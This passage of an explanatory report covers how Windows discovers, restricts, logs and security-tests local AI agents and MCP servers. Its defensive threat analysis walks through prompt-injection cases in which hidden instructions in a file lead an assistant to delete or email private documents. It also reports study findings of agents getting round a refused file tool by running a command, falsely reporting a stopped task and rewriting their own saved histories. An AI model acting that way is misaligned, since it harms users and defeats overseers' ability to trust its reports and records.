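Trent recommends merging the lists instead of waiting for them to match. To remove duplicates, an administrator can identify a remote server by its web address and a local one by its start command plus its package or path. Each entry should also record the server's tools, its owner, who uses it and whether the company has approved it. On PCs with the registry, the administrator would have to add the output of `odr mcp list`, which may leave out servers that the user has refused.

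### How Microsoft finds local agents

Agent 365 is Microsoft's console for managing a company's agents. According to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026), it identifies agents on Windows PCs by combining information from Defender, Entra and Intune, the device-management service, which lists installed apps.

Defender supplies the most detail. According to Microsoft, it counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders for one user on one PC is a single entry. Each entry shows the agent's version, process and configured MCP servers, and whether the agent approves its own actions automatically, according to Microsoft's discovery instructions. An administrator can therefore look first for agents that have many servers and approve their own actions.

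The number of agent types that Microsoft's Agent 365 can discover on PCs grew quickly in 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), discovery covered only OpenClaw when Agent 365 was released in May, and a later preview covered more than 20 types. After Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, the figure was 60 and due to rise to 65, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises a report by Dark Reading. A week after the conference, Nair (2026) gave a figure of 40 in *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre*. The lower figure may count only the agents in one console, or the new types may not have reached every customer yet.

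The 60 types cover fewer than 60 products if Microsoft still counts as it did in Defender's earlier list, which included Claude Code twice, as a command-line agent and as a VS Code extension. An agent that a programmer has just written won't match any type on the list, however long the list is.

Defender's discovery requires a Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 licence, and Defender must be the active antivirus on the PC. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, notes that companies using another maker's endpoint security software can't get the discovery feature.

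### Blocking a PC and limiting an agent

If a company doesn't want a particular agent, Intune can cut off any PC that has it:

1. The administrator finds the app's identifier in Intune's app inventory.
2. The administrator adds it to a software compliance policy and assigns the policy to a group of users or devices.
3. Intune marks a PC in that group as noncompliant if the app is installed.
4. Conditional Access, the part of Entra that decides who may open company resources, blocks the PC until the user removes the app and Intune checks again.

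The mark has no effect unless the administrator also sets a Conditional Access rule that requires compliant devices. The block then covers the whole PC, even when the agent isn't running. An employee who installed a chat app out of curiosity could lose access to email, files and Teams, as KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* points out.

The policy is least effective against the agents that can do the most on a PC. It covers Microsoft Store apps and registered desktop programs, but administrators can't select editor extensions, npm packages or standalone programs. It could therefore block a PC with ChatGPT's desktop app but allow one with an npm coding agent that frequently runs commands. Intune also doesn't collect an app inventory until an administrator assigns a policy to collect it.

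For agents that a company approves, an administrator can use Intune to limit the access that Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) allow. The administrator marks folders as denied, read-only or read-write, decides whether the agent gets network access, and applies these limits to one supported agent or to all of them. When an agent requests a container that would exceed the limits, Windows denies the request and returns enough information for the agent to request less access. For instance, if a coding agent requests both a project folder and a folder of saved passwords, Windows can refuse, and the agent can try again with only the project folder.

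The company's ceiling stops an agent's developer, or a misled model, from choosing looser limits than the company allows. But Windows checks the limits against the ceiling only when an agent requests a container, so an agent that runs commands without one isn't affected. The ceiling initially covers only MXC's process containers, and only for GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. It doesn't appear to govern the agent sessions in which Windows runs registered servers.

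### What was ready after Ignite 2026

In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) reviewed Microsoft's announcements for Intune administrators and found that nearly all were previews. The table combines that review with Microsoft's own descriptions.

| Feature | Status after Ignite |
|---|---|
| MXC on Windows 11 | Generally available |
| MXC's learning and permissive mode | Generally available |
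| Defender's runtime protection for local agents | Generally available on Windows with Plan 2 |
| Discovery of local agents through Agent 365 and Intune | Preview |
| Intune software compliance policy | Public preview, still so on 5 December |
| Intune ceiling for MXC containers | Preview |
| Entra's logging of MCP traffic | Preview in August |

Microsoft (2026) described the MXC policies as "rolling out" at Ignite, so some companies may not have had them in November. The learning and permissive mode lets administrators watch what an agent does before they enforce limits. Burgerhout recommends starting in this mode, because a developer's tool may depend on something the company is about to block.

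### What Windows records about a request

An inventory shows that an agent could have used a server, but an investigator needs logs to find out whether it did. Microsoft promised in *Furthering Windows as the premier platform for developers governed by security* (2025) that the MCP proxy would log every interaction between agents and servers. Origin found part of that logging in the preview.

After a consent check, Windows writes an event called `MCPConsentOutcome` through Event Tracing for Windows (ETW), the system that Windows components use to report their activity. The event has these fields:

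| Field | Likely meaning | Value in Origin's test |
|---|---|---|
| `ActivityId` | A shared ID for events that belong together | Empty |
| `ClientId` | The host | WinDbg's package identity |
| `ServerId` | The server | The sample server's package, extension and name |
| `Outcome` | The result of the check | "Allowed" |
| `Message` | Extra details | Empty |

ETW adds the time and the process that wrote the event. There is no field for a tool, a file or the user's request.

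Origin captured this event while Windows was filtering the list of servers for a host. An "Allowed" event therefore shows that a host passed the check for a server, but not that it called a tool. If Windows writes an event for every server it checks, a host could produce a dozen events just by listing the registry.

The proxy's code can write about two dozen other events, including some for tool calls, listing servers and starting `odr.exe`. Origin doesn't list their fields, and Microsoft's documentation includes only the statement that users and administrators can "log and audit interactions" between clients and servers, so it's unclear whether Windows logs a call's arguments or its result. An administrator can check a particular build by tracing the provider `Windows-AI-MCP`, asking an agent to move a file with an unusual name, and searching the trace for that name.

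ETW normally discards events unless a trace is already collecting them. Starting a trace generally takes administrator rights or membership of a special group, so most employees couldn't do it on a company PC. An administrator could also stop the trace or delete its file. Microsoft says in its principles for agents that Windows "should" have a "tamper-evident audit log", which would show such changes, but nothing in Origin's account suggests that the preview has one.

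### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

Agent accounts help administrators trace actions because Windows records which account performed each one. A contained server opens files under the agent account, and Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) tells administrators to observe these accounts with the usual account and event log tools. The account alone may not identify the server, since several of a host's servers probably share it.

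The method fails for agents that run as the user. If a coding agent in Terminal deletes a file, Windows records the employee's account, just as it would if the employee had typed the command. The process and its parent processes may point to the agent, and Defender records some agents' activity for investigators, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365*.

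Online services have the same problem when an agent uses an employee's login. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID addresses this by giving an agent its own identity. Microsoft (2026) announced at Ignite that agents from more companies' cloud platforms would get their own identities, and that security teams could restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee, which would be much less disruptive than blocking the whole PC. On some of these platforms, Agent 365 also shows what someone asked the agent to do and which tools it called. Windows has no equivalent record for a local assistant using the registry.

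### Investigating a deleted file

Suppose an employee finds on Tuesday that `lease.pdf` has disappeared from Documents. The PC's assistant can use two servers from the registry: File Explorer and another company's clean-up server, which has a tool called `delete_file`. The employee also uses a coding agent in Terminal.

The investigator starts with the Windows security log, which can record who deletes files, but only if an administrator had already turned on auditing for that folder. Here, it shows that the agent account deleted the file at 14:05 on Monday using `cleanup.exe`. The employee and the coding agent probably didn't delete it, because both use the employee's account. The File Explorer server is also unlikely to have deleted it, because it runs in `shellhost.exe` and has no tool for deleting files.

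Next, the investigator looks for MCP events from about 14:05. A consent event would identify the assistant and the clean-up server, and a tool-call event would suggest that the assistant made a request at that time. If `ActivityId` is empty, as in Origin's test, the investigator has to match these events by time, which is unreliable if two hosts were using the server at the same time. If the trace is complete and has no tool call, the server may have deleted the file on its own, as a hostile server could.

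None of these records contains the instruction the assistant followed. To find it, the investigator needs the assistant's history, including the user's request, everything the model read and the exact tool calls. This history might show that the employee asked only for a list of duplicates, and that the assistant then read a downloaded text file containing a hidden instruction to delete the lease. Some hosts can export such records. For example, Origin's security product collects events through the AI tools' telemetry and hooks, according to its documentation.

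| Question | Best record | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Which account and program deleted the file? | Windows security log | Nobody had turned on auditing for the folder |
| Which server was it? | Program name, supported by `ServerId` | The program runs several servers |
| Which host was it? | `ClientId` | No trace was running, or several agents share one identity |
| Which tool call deleted it? | The host's history | The host doesn't keep arguments, or the server acted alone |
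| Where did the instruction come from? | The host's history and the files the agent read | The history leaves out file contents, or someone deleted the file |

Asking the assistant why it deleted the lease is less reliable than checking the logs. The model may give a plausible explanation that doesn't match them, and the hidden instruction may still be in its context, where it could influence the answer.

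If the coding agent had deleted the file instead, the log would show the employee's account and perhaps PowerShell. The registry would produce no MCP events, and the agent's history would be almost the only way to tell its command from one the employee typed.

### The privacy cost of fuller logs

Logging every argument and result would make this investigation much easier, but it would also copy the user's private data into the log. If an agent read a tax return, for example, the log would contain its text. Administrators could then read a document they may have no right to open, and the copy would remain after the user deleted the original. The log would also attract attackers, because it would collect text from many files and any passwords the agent handled.

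Logging only the file paths for the sorting job would still produce several hundred lines, and names such as `divorce-lawyer-invoice.pdf` reveal private information by themselves. For network logging, Entra has to decrypt employees' connections to see MCP traffic from PCs, and this can expose much more than MCP messages.

A reasonable compromise for most companies would be to log the time, host, server, tool, file path and outcome of each call, but not the contents of files. Such a log would have been enough to connect the lease to one call from one host. The assistant could keep the full conversation encrypted on the PC for a few weeks, and the company could require a second person's approval before an investigator opens it. The drawback is that some attacks would be discovered only after the sole record of the instruction had expired.

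## How the security of these features is tested

Logs can show what an agent did on one PC, but a company deciding whether to turn on the registry also needs to know what an attacker could make an agent do. Six steps can help a tester find out. The early steps require little more than documentation and a diagram, while the last involves attacking a working agent many times.

| Step | What it can find | What it can miss |
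|---|---|---|
| Draw the trust boundaries | Places where the design has no check | Mistakes in the code of a check |
| List every entry point | Forgotten or undocumented ways in | Whether an attacker could exploit them |
| Write down who should be able to do what | Rules that are unclear or contradictory | Programs and actions that nobody thought to include |
| Test each of those rules | Checks that are missing or give the wrong answer | Harm from a series of permitted actions |
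| Test the containment | Files and networks that the limits fail to cover | Unknown flaws in the operating system's core |
| Attack the whole agent | Whether the model follows hidden instructions, and what happens if it does | Attacks that the tester didn't think of |

### Boundaries and entry points

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system with different authority. In the sorting job, the text of a downloaded file crosses a boundary when it reaches the model. The model's call crosses another when the assistant passes it to `odr.exe`, and a third when the proxy passes it to a server under the agent account. At each crossing, the tester writes down what the receiving part checks. Windows checks the host's identity at `odr.exe`, but it doesn't check the file's text before the model acts on it, so the tester can see the risk of prompt injection from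 the diagram alone.

Trust boundaries are easy to draw in the wrong place. Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, an attack on the agent-building program AutoGen Studio. The program's controls for MCP servers accepted connections only from the developer's own computer. A check on which website had opened the connection would stop a hostile page in the developer's normal browser, but a page loaded by a browsing agent on the same computer counts as local and can pass the check. The program's login check also did not cover the MCP controls. A diagram that treated everything on the computer as trusted would have hidden the problem.

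An entry point is any place where someone can send input across a boundary. For the Windows registry, the list would include at least these:

- the manifests that Windows reads when someone registers a server
- the commands of `odr.exe`
- MCP messages from hosts and servers, including the contents of tool results
- the internal interfaces that check access and store consent
- the policy settings
- the consent dialog, which displays a name that the publisher chose

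Microsoft documents the `odr.exe` commands and the manifest format, but a tester who relied on the documentation would miss the internal interfaces.

### How Origin found the undocumented parts

Reverse engineering means working out how a program behaves without its source code. Origin's researchers began with `odr.exe` and found that it does little more than load a library called `OSClient.NET.dll` and pass the command to it. They then followed the library's calls in a debugger until one of them left the process.

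That call went through COM and carried the ID of the interface it used. The researchers looked up the ID in the Windows settings database and found that the interface belonged to the Capability Access Manager. They set a breakpoint there, which makes the debugger pause when the program reaches a chosen function, and read the host and server names from memory. To find where the service keeps its decisions, they checked which files it had open.

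This work revealed two internal interfaces with eight functions in total. One function, `SetConsent`, stores a user's decision. Origin described a check on who may call the function that looks up access, so a tester should call `SetConsent` from an ordinary program to confirm that it has the same protection. Origin also found a fixed list of test programs beside the list of hosts that Windows rejects, but set it aside as irrelevant to the research. A tester could also check whether a program gains anything by taking one of those names.

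Tracing shows only the code that runs during the trace. Origin didn't trace every function, and some behaviour depends on hidden feature switches that Microsoft can set differently on different PCs. The results therefore apply to one build with one set of switch settings, and a tester has to repeat the important checks after an update.

### Writing and testing an access table

An access table lists programs in rows and actions in columns. This one assumes default settings on a PC whose user has approved one host for the File Explorer server and refused another. Neither host runs in a container.

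| Program | Find the server | Call its tools | Open files in Documents | Change consent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved host | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refused host | No | No | Yes | No |
| Another company's contained server, without file permission | No | No | No | No |
| Service running as SYSTEM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Writing the table can expose problems before testing starts. The host that was refused a server can still open Documents because it still runs with the user's rights. The answers for the contained server are what a user would want, but Microsoft's documentation doesn't guarantee the first two. A contained server can run other programs in the agent session, possibly including `odr.exe`.

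To check the table's entries, a tester could write small host programs with different package identities and place a file containing a unique phrase in Documents. Each "No" needs a matching test that should succeed, because a server that is broken for everyone would also appear to correctly refuse the programs that should be refused. The tester should then check the result on the disk, since the tool's report may be wrong.

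One cell already fails in part, because a refused host can still find the server's name in the Windows catalogue of app extensions. The host still can't call the server's tools, so whether this matters depends on what the rule was meant to prevent.

Some flaws appear only after a change, so the tests are worth repeating after the user withdraws an approval during an open connection, the publisher adds a tool, or a second person logs on. Passing every test in the table still doesn't rule out the invoice attack, because reading a document and sending an email are both permitted.

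### Scanning servers for flaws

A code scanner searches a server's source code for dangerous patterns. For example, it might flag a tool that inserts text from the model into a system command, because an attacker could use that text to run another command. Better scanners trace the text through the program to determine whether the code checks it before it reaches the command.

Scanning takes few resources, so a company can scan every server it considers using. But a scanner can't inspect a remote server's code or easily determine intent. A mail server that secretly sends copies of messages to its maker uses much the same code as one that sends copies at the user's request.

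A scanner's usefulness depends on how often it misses a bad server, how often it flags a good one, and how common bad servers are. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which reads tool descriptions instead of code, caught 20 of 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Suppose a scanner with those error rates checked 1,000 servers, of which 20 were malicious:

- It would catch about 9 of the 20 malicious servers.
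- It would also flag about 71 of the 980 honest ones.
- Only about 11% of its warnings would be correct.
- About 1.2% of the servers that passed would still be malicious, down from 2% at the start.

The 2% is an assumption, and a code scanner would have different error rates. But the calculation shows why a company needs someone to review the warnings, and why a clean scan is only modest evidence that a server is safe. Scanner makers who report only the share of attacks caught leave out the false alarm rate, which buyers also need.

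### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means sending a program large numbers of unusual inputs and watching for failures. For `move_file`, these might include extremely long paths, folder names containing `..`, and names that Windows reserves for devices. Many fuzzers record which code each input reaches, then keep and alter the inputs that reach new code. This lets them test code deep inside a program without anyone writing each test by hand.

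A fuzzer detects crashes easily but needs extra rules to recognise other failures. If `move_file` puts a document in the wrong folder and reports success, the program hasn't crashed, so the tester has to add a check that no file leaves the permitted folder.

The best targets for testing are programs that read an attacker's data and run with high privileges. `OSClient.NET.dll` appears to use .NET, which prevents many memory errors. The Capability Access Manager runs as SYSTEM, and OSV's *CVE-2026-20851* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds read in it, where a program reads memory beyond the data it should be using. Fuzzing is good at finding such errors. Because the service rejects most callers, a tester would have to send the inputs through `odr.exe` or run the fuzzer as SYSTEM. A flaw that only SYSTEM can reach is much less serious, since SYSTEM already controls the PC.

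Fuzzing wouldn't reveal that one file permission applies to all of a host's servers, because Microsoft designed Windows to work this way and it causes no error.

### Testing the containment

A tester can check containment without a model by replacing the server with a program that tries to break every limit. In an agent session, the program would try to open a document before and after the user grants file access, read a saved SSH key, and click on the user's desktop. It should also try to connect to another device on the home network and to read files that a different server saved under the agent account, since Microsoft's documentation is unclear on both.

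For Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), testers can use `wxc-exec.exe`, a program that runs a command under a chosen policy. According to a developer's notes on MXC, by October 2026 it could enforce lists of forbidden paths on Windows, which the preview couldn't. On some PCs it does this by temporarily adding "deny" entries to the files' permissions, so one useful test is to stop a container abruptly and check whether Windows removes the entries.

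According to the same notes, MXC can't filter connections by website, address or port on macOS, and its documentation suggests using a proxy to restrict website access. A policy that passes on Windows therefore needs a separate test on a Mac.

Passing these tests shows that the limits work when the operating system works correctly, but an attacker might instead exploit a flaw in the kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI system to search for such flaws. They submitted 59 bug reports, 33 of which received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. They also demonstrated eight exploits that gave a local user full control of the system.

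Sandboxed code may not be able to reach all of those bugs, because many sandboxes block some requests to the kernel. Still, eight working exploits from one project suggest that a determined attacker could find another.

### Comparing agents with operating systems

Lists of known attacks are a poor way to find protections that nobody has thought to build, so *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from operating system textbooks. The researchers listed 116 operating system mechanisms, such as memory limits and audit logs, and looked for an equivalent of each in agent software. Ring 0 is the processor mode in which a kernel runs with full control, and the title refers to agents that use all of the user's authority by default.

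The protections were judged by three criteria that James Anderson published in 1972 for a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a resource. A program must not be able to bypass or alter the monitor, and the monitor must be simple enough to verify.

Only 11 of the 116 mechanisms worked in agents much as they do in an operating system. Another 65 were missing. In 26 cases the function existed, but its protection depended on the model following instructions or on a check that could be bypassed by another route. The remaining 14 behaved differently, including an audit log that the agent can rewrite.

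Most of these judgements were based on documentation and design, so Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In some runs, a fixed script made the tool calls, which showed what the software would block regardless of the model's behaviour. In others, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the actions, usually with five runs per test.

In scripted runs, a command could reach a private server on the test network under all three agents. When the model chose the actions, it reached the server in all five runs with Codex CLI, one with Gemini CLI and none with Claude Code, where it never tried to connect. A tester who relied only on the model's choices might have wrongly concluded that Claude Code blocked access to the server.

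Several other results apply to the tests described above:

- **Another route:** Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but the model could use a command instead. It wrote the file that way in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused.
- **False reports:** Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task while the process kept running.
- **Altered history:** All three agents accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a message from the user. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own saved conversations when running without permission checks.

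The altered history is a problem for investigations like the one into the deleted lease, which relied on a history the assistant might have been able to change.

The experiments confirmed the original judgement for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven and changed it for two. This suggests that judgements based on a careful reading of documentation are useful but often wrong in their details. Li and colleagues tested three command-line agents with one model and didn't test the Windows registry or measure how often attacks succeed.

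Anderson's criteria can still help assess the Windows MCP proxy. A program may be able to bypass the proxy by starting a server's file directly, so the proxy may not check every call. The consent database does better, because ordinary programs can't alter it. Outsiders can't easily verify either one, since Origin needed a debugger to learn how they work.

### Microsoft's promises compared with the preview

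In May 2025, Microsoft promised four security controls for MCP on Windows and five requirements for servers in the registry. The table compares them with Microsoft's documentation from June 2026 and the preview that Origin examined in March 2026. It lists the parts of two controls separately because their results differ.

| Promise | What the documentation and preview show | Result |
|---|---|---|
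| All traffic passes through a trusted proxy | Local packaged servers get a proxy command, but a program may be able to start the server directly, and remote entries give a plain address | Partial |
| The proxy makes every operation auditable | The preview has events for consent and tool calls, but public sources don't show what the tool-call events contain | Partial |
| Users approve each pair of client and tool | Users approve a host and a whole server | Absent |
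| Users can give permission for individual resources | Files are the only resource, and one choice covers six folders | Partial |
| Only servers that meet a security baseline appear in the registry | Packaged servers have requirements, but a remote server needs only an address | Partial |
| Isolation limits each server to the privileges it needs | Servers run in a separate session but share file access and can all use the internet | Partial |
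| Servers must have signed code | Full app packages do, but remote servers and program files outside a package may not | Partial |
| Servers can't change their tool definitions while running | Microsoft documents the rule, but Origin found only a check that the static list is present and valid | Unknown |
| Servers must undergo security testing | Microsoft's current requirements for contained servers don't include it | Absent |
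| Servers must have a package identity | Contained servers must, but remote servers don't | Partial |
| Servers must declare the privileges they need | A server declares a request for files, but other servers gain the same access without declaring it | Partial |

The marking is strict, since signing and package identity would both count as present if the promises covered only servers in full app packages. Microsoft also said in 2025 that the requirements might change and that it might not enforce every control during the private preview. It promised enforcement by default in the final release, so a partial result doesn't yet mean that it has broken its promise.

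Approval for each tool and security testing of servers are the clearest gaps. Microsoft may have postponed or dropped either one, and its documentation for the preview doesn't state which. The "unknown" result would be the easiest to settle. A tester could register a harmless server, change one word in a tool's description while the server is running, and see which text, if any, the host receives.

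Microsoft's 2025 plan also listed future defences, such as isolating prompts and having a second language model check the first. These defences had no release date, so they don't belong in the comparison.

### Attacking the whole agent

The last step is to test the combination of model, host, servers and Windows settings that people will use. For the invoice attack, a tester would put a fake tax return in the Documents folder, hide instructions in an invoice, and run an email server that records messages without delivering them. Some runs should contain no attack, to check whether the agent can do the job. As in the RedTeamCUA tests, the tester should record whether the agent tried to send the tax return and whether the message left the PC.

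Security software belongs in this test as well. Microsoft said in June 2026 that Defender protects all Windows customers against prompt injection in real time, including those who use it as their home antivirus. Running the same attacks with Defender on and off would show how much it protects a particular assistant.

Suppose 300 attacks all fail. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

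p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

Even if a system blocks all 300 attacks in a test, attacks could still succeed about once in 100 tries. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Failed attacks, with no success | Highest rate consistent with the result | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
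| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Small tests can also overstate how often something happens. Li and colleagues note that when it happens in five runs out of five, the true rate could still be as low as 57%.

These calculations apply differently to a fixed rule, such as a file permission. A permission that blocks a request once should block it every time, so testers learn more from trying different paths than from repeating one request 300 times. The main exceptions are flaws that depend on timing.

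### Why real attacks aren't independent

Sending a model the same hidden instruction 300 times mostly tests whether it resists that one wording. The model may resist every time and still follow the instruction when someone translates it into another language.

Attack success rates can also differ greatly between scenarios. In Anthropic's screen test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, but 200 attempts at each of the 14 scenarios breached only one. If the 0.5% rate had applied to every scenario, the same number of attempts would have breached about nine. The average therefore overstates the risk in most scenarios.

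The largest problem is that an adaptive attacker studies why an attempt failed and changes the next one, so the chance of success can rise with each try. In a hypothetical case, the chance starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each time, reaching 10% on the hundredth attempt. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then more than 99%, compared with 9.5% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%. The automated attacker in the Gemini 3.5 Flash tests showed this effect, more than tripling its success rate with feedback.

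A test against a fixed set of attacks puts an upper limit on the success rate only for attacks like those in the set. In a more useful test, the attacker knows how the defences work and can make many attempts, and the testers report how often the defences fail in each scenario after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Even then, the result depends on the attacker's skill, so a more skilled attacker may later succeed more often.

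### Which flaws Microsoft intends to fix

Microsoft uses its servicing criteria for Windows to decide whether to treat a flaw found by a tester as a security vulnerability. If the flaw breaks the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is serious enough, Microsoft intends to release a security update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it considers a fix for a later version of Windows.

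In these criteria, a security boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft lists ten, including those between users, logon sessions, processes and virtual machines. It also lists the AppContainer sandbox, which MXC uses for basic containment on Windows. By default, an unlisted component isn't a boundary. Neither the on-device registry nor MXC is listed, but Microsoft last revised the criteria in May 2026, before MXC's release.

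Flaws in the newer features may still count if they break an older boundary. The table applies the criteria to some likely findings, but Microsoft would decide each case.

| Finding | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| A contained server opens a file that Windows should deny to its account | A break in the boundary between users |
| A server in an agent session controls the user's desktop without permission | A break in the boundary between sessions |
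| Code in an MXC process container gets around the AppContainer's limits | A break in the AppContainer boundary |
| MXC creates a policy that allows too many files | Unclear, because the code stays within the limits it received |
| A program uses a server without the user's consent | Unclear, because the criteria don't mention agent consent |
| An administrator changes the consent database | Probably not a vulnerability |
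| A hidden instruction makes an approved agent email a tax return | Probably not a broken boundary, because every program used access it had |

How Microsoft treats agent consent matters most for the registry. Microsoft considers two older protections, User Account Control and Controlled Folder Access (which protects chosen folders from suspicious programs), to be extra layers of defence, and doesn't promise a security update when someone bypasses them. It could treat agent consent the same way. But Microsoft does intend to fix flaws that let an account reach a resource without authorisation, and a consent bypass might count as one.

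Microsoft's position on MXC is also unclear. According to the developer's notes, Microsoft removed the preview's warning against treating MXC as a security boundary from the code repository on 6 October 2026, the day before the first stable release, without changing any containment methods. The notes still recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker.

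Removing the warning doesn't commit Microsoft to fixing every escape. Researchers have a good argument that it should fix escapes from process containers on Windows, because those containers rely on the AppContainer boundary. This argument doesn't apply to macOS and Linux, where MXC relies on other systems' sandboxes. A company that plans to run hostile code in MXC should ask Microsoft which container types it covers with security updates.

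### Published vulnerabilities

No published CVE appears to name the on-device registry or MXC. The closest known flaws are in the Capability Access Manager, which stores the registry's consent decisions but also has older functions. The out-of-bounds read could disclose information to a local attacker, and CVE-2026-21221, listed in Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2026), could give a local attacker greater privileges. Both became public on 13 January 2026.

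Neither description mentions MCP. Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-21221 in ordinary releases of Windows 11, which didn't include the registry, so the flaw was probably in an older part of the service. On a PC without the fix, an attacker who used the flaw to gain SYSTEM rights could still have changed the consent database to approve any host for any server.

In October, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News claimed to have escaped the MXC sandbox but gave no evidence when asked. The lack of confirmed escapes is mildly reassuring, but MXC's stable version had been available for only two months by early December. The registry had been in preview for about a year. Microsoft's servicing criteria apply to supported versions of Windows, so the company could fix a flaw in a preview build without publishing a CVE.
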